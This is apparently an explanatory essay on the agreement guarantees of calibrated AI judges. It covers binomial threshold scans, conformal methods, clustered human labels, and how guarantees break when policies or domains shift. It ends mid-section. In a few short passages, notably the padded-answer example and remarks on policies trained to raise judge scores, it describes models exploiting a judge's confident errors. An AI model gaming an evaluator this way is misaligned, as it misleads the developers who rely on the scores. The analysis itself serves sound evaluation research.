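# When the Guarantees of Calibrated AI Judges Fail: Distribution Shift and Optimization Against the Judge

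## What a calibrated judge promises and what the promise assumes

An AI judge is a language model that grades what other language models write. It can score an answer to a question, give it a yes or no, or pick the better of two answers. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. Judges now rank chatbots, check whether AI agents finished their tasks, and supply the reward signal in training. The model being graded is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. We can think of a policy as a probability distribution that, for each prompt, makes some responses likely and others rare.

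How often a judge agrees with people depends on the question. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether AI agents know when not to act, gave its judge the narrow question of whether an agent had held back. The judge disagreed with the majority vote of three people on 4 of 200 agent responses. It is harder to predict which of two chat answers people will prefer. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), GPT-4 judged such pairs from real user conversations and matched the human choice about 78% of the time.

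A calibrated judge attaches a confidence score to each verdict. If the score is below a threshold, the judge abstains and passes the case to a stronger judge or to a person. The share of cases on which it gives a verdict is its acceptance rate. Abstaining makes an agreement guarantee possible: people will disagree with at most a share α of the verdicts the judge gives. The guarantee is based on a set of human-labelled examples, the calibration set, and it covers only outputs drawn in the same way as those examples. Switching to a new model changes which outputs reach the judge, as does picking the sample the judge scores highest from many, or training a model to increase the judge's score.

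Accepting every verdict with a confidence above 0.90 is a reliable way to get 90% agreement with people only if a confidence of 0.90 really means 90% agreement. Jung and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses. The judge matched people on 72% of the pairs, and the average distance between its confidence and its actual rate of agreement was 0.22, on the overconfident side. A newer model has a similar problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna multiple-choice questions about legal holdings, some of which had no correct option. On those, it picked an option 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. This was not a judging task, but a judge's confidence comes from the same kind of model.

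A better score helps but cannot provide the guarantee by itself. Jung and colleagues propose Simulated Annotators, which prompts the judge several times, each time with a few past choices by a different human annotator, and averages the resulting probabilities. This reduced the calibration gap on AlpacaEval to about 0.10 but did not eliminate it.

### Setting the threshold

It comes from counting. The developer collects comparisons for which people have recorded their preference (the majority choice, where several people labelled the same pair). The developer also picks two numbers: α, the tolerable share of disagreement among accepted verdicts, and δ, the tolerable chance that the calibration set turns out to be an unlucky draw. The procedure then looks for a confidence threshold λ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

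P(verdict matches the human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose there are 500 labelled comparisons, α is 0.10 and δ is 0.10. At some threshold the judge accepts 200 of them, and people disagree with 12 of those 200 verdicts, an observed disagreement rate of 6%. The true rate over an unlimited number of such cases might be higher, because 200 cases are a small sample.

The exact binomial upper bound on the true disagreement rate is the largest rate at which 12 or fewer disagreements in 200 would occur with probability at least δ. Here it is about 0.088. If the true rate were 10%, 12 or fewer disagreements would occur only about 3% of the time. Since 0.088 is below 0.10, the threshold passes and the developer can certify the judge at α = 0.10. The threshold would have passed with up to 14 disagreements.

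One threshold that passes may be stricter than necessary, and a stricter threshold wastes human labour. So the procedure scans. It starts with a very high threshold, computes the bound, moves to a slightly laxer one, and goes on until the bound first rises above α. The last threshold before that point is the one to use. (With fewer than 22 accepted cases even a perfect record leaves the bound above 0.10, so in practice the scan has to begin at a threshold that admits at least that many.)

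Testing many thresholds on the same data normally requires a correction, because one of them may pass by luck. Jung and colleagues avoid the correction by fixing the order of the tests in advance, a method they take from Peter Bauer's 1991 work on clinical trials. The scan can end at a threshold whose true disagreement rate exceeds α only if the first such threshold on the way down passes its test. The probability of that is at most δ by the binomial bound, however many thresholds lie further down. Jung and colleagues therefore prove that the threshold at the end of the scan satisfies the inequality above with probability at least 1 − δ.

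The theorem holds regardless of the judge's quality. A weak judge, or one with a poor confidence score, accepts fewer cases. δ limits how often a random calibration set leads to a threshold that breaks the promise, not the share of verdicts that are wrong. With δ = 0.10, up to one in ten developers who follow the procedure will end up with such a threshold, and their certificates will look the same as everyone else's.

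The experimental results agree with the arithmetic. Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement on a dataset of Reddit post summaries, using 500 labels and δ = 0.1, and ran the procedure on 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data. It reached that target in 90.8% of the splits while giving a verdict on 55.7% of the cases. A cruder method, which uses the observed rate without the binomial bound, reached the target in only 47.5% of splits with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, about what one would expect from a threshold set right at the limit.

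Those figures come from a cascade of judges. Each case goes first to Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model. If its confidence is too low, the case moves to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also too low, the cascade gives no verdict. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated only on the cases that earlier judges left undecided, with an error allowance of δ/3. The disagreement rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it cannot exceed the worst of them, and the three allowances add up to δ. On chat conversations, with a target of 85%, the cascade gave a verdict on 63% of cases and needed GPT-4-turbo for fewer than a fifth of those verdicts.

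All three judges belong to the GPT-4 generation or earlier, so the acceptance rates are out of date, but the procedure is still in use. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) keeps the 500 labels and the δ of 0.1 but replaces the confidence score with a learned one. It also tests taking the confidence score at face value and setting the threshold at 1 − α, with GPT-4 as judge and a target of 85%. On two of its four datasets, this shortcut missed the target in every run.

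### Independent draws and exchangeable ones

The proof of the theorem uses its assumptions in the step where Jung and colleagues write the number of disagreements among the accepted cases as a binomial variable. This treats every accepted case as having the same probability of disagreement, independently of the others, which is right if the cases are independent draws from a single distribution. Labels that share an annotator or a prompt may not be independent. Each case includes the prompt and both responses, so the distribution also depends on the policies that wrote the responses. A different policy can change the probability of disagreement, although the procedure did work in one test on chat models absent from the calibration set.

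*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a weaker assumption than independence and gives a weaker guarantee in return. It assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Suppose a bag holds eight slips of paper, six marked "agree" and two marked "disagree", and someone draws them one by one without putting any back. The draws depend on each other, because once both "disagree" slips are out, every remaining slip must be an "agree". But they are still exchangeable, because every order of the eight slips is equally likely. The last slip therefore has the same two-in-eight chance of being a "disagree" as the first. If the first seven slips came from this bag and the eighth from another bag, a slip's position would carry information, and the draws would no longer be exchangeable.

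*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows why this matters with a proof for a simpler kind of loss, one that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Suppose we could use all n calibration cases and the one test case to choose the laxest threshold at which their average loss is at most α. If we know the n + 1 cases but not their order, exchangeability means that the test case is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss therefore equals their average loss, which is at most α.

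Only that last step uses exchangeability, and the proof needs it. If a new policy wrote the test case, that case is no longer equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the average loss over all n + 1 does not limit its loss. The rest of the proof deals with the missing label for the test case. The real procedure assumes the worst possible loss there, which makes the threshold a little stricter, and a stricter threshold cannot raise a loss of this kind.

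SCOPE applies the idea to judges by computing a total for each threshold. Every accepted verdict that matches the human label adds α, every accepted verdict that doesn't subtracts 1 − α, and SCOPE chooses the laxest threshold with a total of at least 1. In the running example, 188 correct verdicts add 18.8 and 12 wrong ones subtract 10.8, so the total is 8 and the threshold passes. It would pass with up to 19 disagreements in 200, compared with 14 under the binomial bound.

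The extra slack reflects the difference between the two guarantees. SCOPE's guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as test cases. Some calibration sets will produce a threshold with 12% disagreement and others one with 8%, and the guarantee covers only their average. The theorem of Jung and colleagues limits how often a calibration set produces a threshold with more than 10% disagreement. This is more useful for a single high-stakes deployment, because the developer has only one calibration set. SCOPE's guarantee suits someone who calibrates many judges and cares about their overall error rate.

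SCOPE's theorem also has a gap. Its proof equates the expected loss on the test case with the average loss over all n + 1 cases, as in the argument about the heap. But the threshold is computed from only the n calibration cases. Swapping the test case with one of them may change the threshold, so exchangeability does not by itself justify the equation. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues could close this gap because their loss never increases as the threshold gets stricter. The loss for a judge that abstains may increase, because a stricter threshold may discard correct verdicts and keep wrong ones.

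Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, derives a weaker guarantee for a rule closely related to SCOPE's. The guaranteed agreement falls short of 1 − α by at most 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1), where K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one case is removed. With n = 500 labels and α = 0.10, each place lowers the guarantee by about 0.36 percentage points, so a threshold that moves by five places on average would reduce a 90% guarantee to 88.2%. If the confidence score ranks cases sensibly, K should be small. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses a different method to derive a similar correction, which grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate thresholds and shrinks as labels accumulate. It also proves that this correction cannot be removed in general without further assumptions.

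The gap did no visible harm in SCOPE's own experiments. At α = 0.10, the disagreement rate, averaged over 1,000 splits, stayed between 0.097 and 0.099 for four open-weight judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, the acceptance rate ranged from 25% for the smallest judge to 54% for the largest. Part of this is due to how Badshah and colleagues compute confidence. They show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and average the two preferences, so a judge that merely favours whichever answer comes first is correctly scored as uncertain.

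In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the same three researchers (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) let an uncertain judge search the web and try again under a second threshold before it abstains. The judge checks factual answers, and the method again uses the binomial bound and assumes independent draws. At α = 0.20, retrieval raised the acceptance rate of the judge Qwen3-8B on one set of questions from 7% to 82%. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure searches over many pairs and keeps the best. That search calls for a multiple-testing correction, which a fixed order of tests avoids, and Badshah and colleagues report a corrected, more conservative variant separately. In the main results, another language model supplied the "true" labels by comparing each answer with a reference, so the bound there limits disagreement with that model rather than with people.

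### An average over accepted cases

Both kinds of guarantee concern a rate across all accepted cases, not any particular output. A judge can satisfy a certificate at α = 0.10 while being right 98% of the time on most of what it accepts and badly wrong on a small remainder.

Suppose that in 180 of the 200 accepted comparisons, the judge chose an ordinary answer, and people disagreed with 4 of those verdicts, or about 2%. In the other 20, the judge chose a long, neatly formatted answer that did not address the question, and people disagreed with 8, or 40%. These add up to the original 12 disagreements, and the certificate is sound. Then a new policy writes more of the padded answers, so that they account for half of the accepted cases. The judge's threshold has not changed, nor has its verdict or confidence on any given pair, but the disagreement rate is now about 21%. The rate exceeds the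 certified 10% once padded answers make up a little more than a fifth of the accepted cases.

Abstention does not help here because the judge is confident about the padded answers. The judge does tend to abstain where people disagree. Jung and colleagues collected extra human labels and found that on average 90% of annotators sided with the majority on accepted cases, compared with 82% on cases where the judge abstained. But a confidence threshold can only screen out low-confidence errors. High-confidence errors stay in the accepted set, and the certificate limits them only through their share of the calibration data. The procedure does not keep that share fixed once the policy changes.

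Two measures of how far a policy has moved recur throughout this field. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outputs in common. If the share of padded answers among accepted cases goes from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.40. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an output is under the new distribution than under the old. It is the average natural logarithm of that ratio over outputs of the new distribution, measured in nats. In the same example, padded answers have become five times as likely and ordinary ones 0.56 times as likely, so the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln 0.56, or about 0.51 nats. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it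 is infinite if the new policy can produce even one output to which the old one gave a probability of zero.

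## Dependence hidden in the human-labelled calibration set

The binomial bound assumes that 200 accepted cases are independent, but calibration labels often come in groups. A developer may collect several pairs of answers to each prompt, take the answers from a few models, and have a small team of annotators label everything. If the judge misreads a prompt, it will probably misjudge most of the comparisons on that prompt, so each further disagreement adds little information. The certificate can then be wrong when it is issued, even if the policy and the prompts have not changed.

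### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a correction for this, which goes back to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. The design effect is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if the same number of cases were independent. For clusters of m cases each, it is approximately

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intra-class correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses the formula for models that classify texts, with all the texts by one person forming a cluster. If ρ is 0, every case counts in full. If ρ is 1, each cluster counts as a single case. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would be as informative as the ones at hand.

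Suppose the 200 accepted cases in the running example come from 20 prompts, ten from each, and that disagreements on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 200 cases provide about as much information as 71 independent ones. The observed disagreement rate is still 6%, or about 4 disagreements in 71, but the upper bound on the true rate rises from 0.088 to about 0.11. The developer can therefore no longer certify the judge at α = 0.10. A correlation of about 0.09 would be enough to prevent certification.

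Putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula gives only an approximation, because clustered disagreements do not follow a binomial distribution. We can check the result by calculating the chance of a pass when the true disagreement rate is exactly 10%. With 200 independent cases, a pass, meaning 14 or fewer disagreements, would happen about 9% of the time. With the clusters above, it happens more than 20% of the time, at least twice the risk of δ = 0.10 that the developer chose.

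More comparisons on the same 20 prompts would not fix this. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds 20 / 0.2 = 100, and 6 disagreements in 100 still give a bound slightly above 0.10. With more prompts, the developer could pass at the same disagreement rate using about 320 accepted comparisons spread over 32 prompts, or fewer than 120 if each comparison had its own prompt.

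### Prompts, annotators and guidelines

Measured values of ρ for human preferences between chat answers are hard to find, and the nearest figures come from other kinds of data. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, put each of 120 prompts to four models five times, giving 20 answers per prompt. In one comparison between languages, the design effect within prompts was 3.83, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15. The study measured model answers rather than disagreements between people and a judge, so this figure only suggests that 0.2 is a plausible assumption.

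The same study got a design effect of 5.35 when it pooled the two groups of prompts it was comparing, because the pooled formula counts the difference between the groups as clustering. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns of a similar mistake with repeated verdicts by one model. An accurate model consistently accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, so its verdicts look highly correlated within items even if its errors are independent. A developer calibrating a judge should therefore compute ρ from the judge's disagreements with people, not from its verdicts.

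Ratings also cluster by annotator. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the outputs of eight systems on 290 items, for a total of 6,960 ratings. The three annotators' mean ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The differences between systems were large relative to the residual noise in individual ratings (F = 18.62), but not relative to the variation in how each annotator ranked the systems (F = 0.59, p = 0.76). Asking annotators to choose between two answers would cancel out one annotator's general harshness, but not a taste for one system's style.

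Since one annotator may label a great many cases, even a tiny correlation matters. Jung and colleagues had 21 people label 600 chat comparisons, with three to five labels for each, to check whether their judge abstained on the cases people find hard. That is at least 85 labels per person on average. At a correlation of just 0.02, clusters of 85 have a design effect of about 2.7. (These labels were not the calibration set, which for chat had one label per comparison.)

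To qualify, those annotators had to score above 80% on ten test examples that Jung and colleagues wrote from their own guidelines. This screening keeps out careless annotators, but it also gives everyone the same interpretation of how to weigh, for example, helpfulness against harmlessness. No design effect can capture this shared interpretation, because annotators who follow the same guideline form a single cluster, and the variance between clusters can't be estimated from one cluster. The certificate therefore covers agreement only with people who apply that guideline.

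Near-duplicate prompts are harder to spot than repeated ones, since nothing in the data marks them as related. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model must safely handle 299 roughly independent harmful requests to rule out a harm rate of 1% with less than a 5% chance of a false certificate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. If those came in families of five close paraphrases with a correlation of 0.2 within each family, they would be equivalent to about 289 independent requests, slightly fewer than the test needs.

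Which groups count as clusters depends on the cases the judge will be used on. If it will only be used on the same 20 prompts, how other prompts might differ does not matter. If the certificate is supposed to cover new models, then models are clusters as well, and a calibration set with answers from six models has only six model clusters, however many comparisons it contains.

### Labels used more than once

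Dependence can also arise after the labels are collected. The threshold scan assumes that the judge and its confidence score were fixed before anyone looked at the calibration labels. The standard procedure in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) meets this assumption by using one part of the data to construct the score and a separate part to set the cutoff. A team with only 500 expensive labels may be tempted to use all of them to improve the judge's prompt, then reuse them to choose among judge models and set the threshold, which violates the assumption.

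Suppose a developer tries ten prompts for the judge, and with each one the judge accepts 200 cases and has a true disagreement rate of exactly 10%. Each prompt has a 9% chance of passing. If the ten results were independent, at least one would pass 62% of the time. But they share the same labelled cases, so the real figure is between 9% and 62%. The fixed order of tests doesn't correct for this, because it only covers choosing a threshold for one given judge.

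The developer could divide δ by ten, but then a threshold would pass only with at most 10 disagreements in 200 accepted cases, and the running example has 12. If the developer instead set half the labels aside for tuning, the other half would yield about 100 accepted cases with 6 disagreements, and the bound would again be slightly above 0.10.

Few-shot examples can cause a smaller version of the same problem. The Simulated Annotators method of Jung and colleagues puts up to 25 labelled comparisons into the judge's prompts. If a developer took these from the calibration set and left them in it, the judge would be tested on cases whose answers it had seen. Suppose it accepted all 25 and got them right, and the full set showed 12 disagreements in 200 cases. Removing the 25 examples from the calibration set fixes the problem but leaves 12 disagreements in 175 cases, which raises the bound from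 0.088 to almost exactly 0.10.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports what can happen when the tuning set is very small. The judge rated directories of code from 1 to 5. Wahi tuned its prompt on 15 directories until it gave exactly the reference score on 80% of them. On the full benchmark of 54 directories, the same prompt matched 51.9%. The 54 include the 15, so if the judge still matched 12 of those, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. (Elsewhere, Wahi describes the tuning subset as ten cases, which would make it about 45%.)

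Wahi calls this overfitting, and some of it must be. With 15 cases, each case counts for almost 7 percentage points, so a prompt can score much higher by fitting two or three directories. But the two groups also have different kinds of labels. Senior engineers scored the 15 and settled their differences by consensus. A language model scored the other 39, after Wahi had tuned it until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average.

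If scores are whole numbers and the labelling model is never off by more than one point, an average error of 0.3 means that it gets 30% of directories wrong. A judge that has not overfitted and matches the engineers 80% of the time everywhere would then match the model's labels on about 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the 39 directories (somewhat more if the two models make the same mistakes), and the reference scores on about 63% of all 54. By this rough estimate, the labels could account for about 17 of the 28 points between 80% and 51.9%, leaving 11 for overfitting and real differences between the directories.

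This division is loose. Wahi measured the 0.3 on the same directories used to tune the labelling model, so the model's other labels may well be worse, which would leave even less to attribute to overfitting. But if the judge and the labelling model share biases, their agreement is too high and hides some of the overfitting. The mix of cases is also uncertain, because Wahi picked directories by a random walk through a codebase, and neighbouring directories may share authors and conventions. The 51.9% comes from the best of six versions of the prompt on the same 54 directories, and the original version matched three fewer.

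Only human-labelled cases not used in the tuning could distinguish these explanations. Wahi did hold out cases in a different experiment, which tuned the prompt of an agent that works on contracts. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 held out. Wahi considers this unlikely to be coincidence, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases.

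### Sampling and splitting by cluster

The simplest fix is to keep one randomly chosen case from each cluster. The remaining cases are independent if the clusters are, so the binomial bound applies again. In the running example this leaves 20 cases, so no threshold can pass at α = 0.10, which requires at least 22. A developer who plans to do this should collect one comparison per prompt from the start.

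Splitting by cluster takes less effort. All comparisons on a prompt go into either tuning or calibration, so that the judge's own prompt cannot be fitted to the prompts that later test it. Checking whether the guarantee holds in practice also requires splitting by cluster. If we split a fixed dataset at random, case by case, the two halves are exchangeable by construction, whatever clusters the dataset contains. The 90.8% success rate that Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 random splits therefore shows that the procedure works for more cases from the same pool, but the test could not have revealed a problem with new prompts.

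A cluster bootstrap uses every label and needs no estimate of ρ. The developer randomly draws 20 prompts with replacement from the original 20, takes all the comparisons on each, and computes the disagreement rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the 90th percentile of these rates serves as the upper bound. This bound is reliable only with many clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 for cluster-robust standard errors, a closely related method. The paper puts the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters, and the running example has 20.

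### Conformal methods for clustered data

Conformal prediction can handle clusters without an approximation. It outputs a set of possible labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, proposed several ways to predict a case from a new cluster. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, then stated the assumption that makes such methods work. They call it hierarchical exchangeability, meaning that the clusters are exchangeable and so are the cases within each cluster.

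Lee and colleagues' method gives each of the K calibration clusters a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among the cluster's cases, so a prompt with fifty comparisons counts no more than a prompt with two. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinitely bad score, which stands in for the new cluster. Lee and colleagues prove that the prediction set covers the true label with probability at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1).

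They compared their method with three of the older ones on simulated data, aiming for 80% coverage. The outcome was a number, so each prediction set was an interval, and a narrower interval is more useful.

| Method | How it sets the cutoff | 10 clusters of 2: coverage, width | 50 clusters of 5: coverage, width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal (Lee and colleagues) | Equal weight per cluster, plus the stand-in | 85.5%, 5.42 | 81.3%, 3.84 |
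| Pooled distributions (Dunn and colleagues) | Equal weight per cluster, no stand-in | 76.6%, 4.36 | 79.5%, 3.69 |
| Double conformal (Dunn and colleagues) | One cutoff within each cluster, then one across clusters | 89.4%, 5.75 | 96.3%, 6.34 |
| Single draw (Dunn and colleagues) | One random case per cluster | 81.8%, 4.82 | 80.5%, 3.85 |

The single draw does well on average, but its cutoff can change a lot depending on which cases are drawn. Dunn and colleagues therefore also average over many draws, though they could prove only 1 − 2α coverage for this version. Lee and colleagues raised the guarantee to 1 − α, provided the cluster sizes are also exchangeable.

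This caution has a large effect when there are few clusters. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, note that the stand-in raises the method's calibration level by (1 − α)/K. With K = 20 prompts and α = 0.10, the target rises from 90% to 94.5%. If the developer has a few labels from the new cluster, their extension uses them to adapt the prediction to that cluster. It assumes that a cluster's size is unrelated to its other characteristics. This would be a bad assumption for accepted comparisons, because a judge accepts more of them on prompts where it is confident.

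None of these theorems gives the agreement guarantee. A judge could give a verdict only when its prediction set contains a single label, but coverage would then limit wrong verdicts as a share of all cases, including those on which the judge abstains. If α is 0.10 and the judge gives a verdict on 40% of cases, as in the running example, people could disagree with up to 25% of its verdicts. Lowering that limit to 10% at the same acceptance rate would require α = 0.04, and the method of Lee and colleagues would then need at least 24 calibration prompts before it could rule out any label. Even then, the guarantee would hold only on average over calibration sets, as SCOPE's does.

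## What changes when the judge meets a new model or a new domain

A certificate based on chat answers from a few models does not cover a new model or a set of legal questions, but the judge may still do well on them. Researchers have tested judges on new chat models and new subjects, and with new settings for the scoring model.

### One event, two descriptions

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of labels for any given input stays the same. In a conditional shift, the relation between input and label changes. Which of the two a new policy causes depends on what we count as the input.

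A new policy causes a covariate shift if we treat the full text, both prompt and response, as the input. The policy writes different responses, but people would label a given response the same way whichever model wrote it. The threshold, however, applies only to the judge's confidence score. If we treat that score as the input, the same policy can cause a conditional shift.

Suppose a judge approves answers one at a time, some of them with a confidence of 0.9. People agree with 96% of these 0.9-confidence approvals when the answer is in plain prose and 66% when it is a bulleted list. Under the old policy, 80% of the answers at this confidence are prose, so overall agreement is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.90, which matches the judge's confidence. The new policy writes more lists, so the share of prose falls to 40% and agreement falls to 0.4 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.78. As with the padded answers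 earlier, the judge is now overconfident only because the mix of answers has changed.

In general, if k stands for the style of the answer and s for the confidence,

P(agree | s) = Σ P(k | s) · P(agree | s, k), summed over the styles k.

The new policy changes the first factor and leaves the second alone.

The problem in this example arises because the judge gives both styles the same confidence. A judge that gave prose 0.96 and lists 0.66 would be calibrated under both policies. With a threshold of 0.90, it would accept 80% of these answers under the old policy and 40% under the new one, and people would agree with 96% of its approvals in both cases. A developer who knew which styles mattered could get the same result by calibrating each style separately.

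Sometimes a shift is conditional even given the full text, meaning that people would now label the same text differently. A new team of annotators may follow a different guideline, or an answer may name an office-holder who has since left. Such a shift is more likely with a new domain than with a new model, because the people who can grade legal answers are rarely the ones who graded the chats. Reweighting the old labels, which can in principle correct a covariate shift, can't correct labels that people would no longer give.

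### Chat models missing from the calibration set

The most reassuring evidence comes from Jung and colleagues. They randomly divided the models in ChatArena, their collection of chat comparisons, into two groups. They calibrated their cascade of judges on comparisons between models in one group and tested it on comparisons between models in the other, repeating this for 1,000 random splits with δ = 0.1. With a target of 70%, the cascade gave a verdict on every case and met the target in 100% of splits. With targets from 75% to 90%, it met the target in 90.7% to 92.5% of splits, close to the 90% that the theorem guarantees when there is no shift.

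The cascade did accept fewer cases, giving a verdict on 55.4% at a target of 85%, compared with 63.2% in the ordinary test. We would expect this from a judge whose confidence falls on unfamiliar answers. The comparison is rough, though, because splitting the models into two groups excludes every pair with one model from each.

Jung and colleagues call this shift realistic, and it does resemble adding one more chat model to a leaderboard, but it was probably mild. Both groups came from the same collection, so their prompts came from similar users and their labels from similar voters. Random assignment also tends to put strong and weak models in both groups, and there is no reason to think anyone had trained these models against this cascade.

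A success rate also doesn't show how far the failed splits fell below the target. At the 85% target, 91% of the splits succeeded, but the average agreement across all splits was 85.2%. If the successful splits averaged 86%, the others must have averaged about 77%.

### Auditing the calibration for each policy

A developer can also check each new policy directly. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose an audit that needs only a small labelled sample. They use labelled answers from a base policy to fit a curve that converts the judge's score into the expected label. The curve can never fall as the score rises, and an optional step lets it also depend on the answer's length. For each new policy, they label a few answers and compute the residuals, which are the true labels minus the predicted ones. If the mean residual is compatible with zero, the developer keeps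 the curve. Otherwise the developer fits a new one or makes no claim about how good the policy is.

They tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five policies. The curve fitted on the base policy transferred to a clone of it, to a premium model and to a version with a different prompt. It failed on a deliberately unhelpful policy, which the calibrated judge rated 0.31 too high on average (a mean residual of −0.31). That is a large error given that their example of a policy's value is 0.72.

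The labels in this experiment came from GPT-5, not from people, so the audit tests whether a cheap judge's calibration to a more expensive model carries over. It cannot detect a bias that the two models share. The five policies also omit an intermediate case, a policy trained to raise the judge's score. Three of the new ones were ordinary variations, and one was deliberately unhelpful.

The calibration itself was clearly worth doing. Without it, 95% confidence intervals based on raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs, whereas the calibrated intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Ranking the policies needs less than measuring their quality, since errors that affect all policies equally cancel out. With GPT-5 labels on 5% of the data, the method put 99% of pairs of policies in the right order, although four of the ten possible pairs include the unhelpful policy.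 (Attempts to evaluate new policies by reweighting old answers did much worse.)

A passed audit is stronger evidence of calibration when it uses more labels. In the example with prose and lists, the mean residual at a confidence of 0.9 is 0.78 − 0.90 = −0.12. With 25 labels, the standard error is about 0.08, so the audit would miss the problem more often than not. With 100 labels, the standard error falls to about 0.04, and the audit would usually detect the problem.

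A mean over all of a policy's answers can also hide errors that cancel. If the curve is too high for answers with high scores and too low for the rest, the mean residual may be zero even though people disagree with far more of the accepted verdicts than before. A developer who cares about the agreement guarantee should therefore audit the accepted cases. Certifying the new policy at the same α and δ takes about as many labels as the original certificate did.

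### Borrowing one model's error rates for another

When comparing two models, it is tempting to label the answers of only one and use the resulting calibration for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can go wrong. The judge here marks every answer as right or wrong and never abstains. It recognizes a right answer with probability q₁ and a wrong answer with probability q₀. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the judge marks a share

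p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

of its answers as right. Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / J, where J = q₀ + q₁ − 1.

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth.

Using the same q₀ and q₁ for two models assumes that the judge's accuracy on right answers is the same for both models, and so is its accuracy on wrong answers. A new model can violate this assumption even if it changes only the distribution of the full text (a covariate shift), because one model's wrong answers may be more convincing than another's.

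The correction then enlarges small differences between models. Suppose two models both have an accuracy of 60%. For the first, q₁ is 0.80 and q₀ is 0.60, so J is 0.40 and the judge marks 64% of the answers as right. For the second, q₀ is the same but q₁ is 0.75, so the judge marks 61% as right. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 60% for the first and (0.61 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.40 = 52.5% for the second. This widens the false gap from 3 points in the raw verdicts to 7.5. The error is proportional to 1/J, so it is largest for weak judges.

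Fiedler found this on real data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge and a shared calibration, the estimate put Qwen ahead by 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the estimate put Qwen ahead by 22 points, and the interval again excluded zero. The raw verdicts also wrongly favored Qwen, but by smaller margins of 13 points with Mistral Large and 12 with Gemma 4 31B.

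Both judges were much weaker on one model's answers than on the other's. Mistral Large, for example, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma 3. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J for each model and reporting the difference. A difference in J is a good warning sign, but estimating it requires labels for both models, which sharing a calibration was meant to avoid. This check can also miss problems. On the mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, yet the shared calibration put Gemma 3 behind by 9 points with one judge and 6 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie.

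Calibrating the judge separately for each model helps, within limits. In biology, the same formula with separate error rates for each model gave intervals about a hundred points wide. The PPI++ method, which starts from each model's accuracy on labelled data and uses the judge only to refine that estimate, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 5.

### Moving to another domain

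A new domain changes the prompts and the answers, and often the standard for grading them. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied judges that read a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, then state the probability that the model's answer is correct. They adjusted these probabilities with several methods, including temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a fitted number, and Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. They fitted each adjustment in one domain and applied it in another, testing 1,176 transfers with 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, code and summaries.

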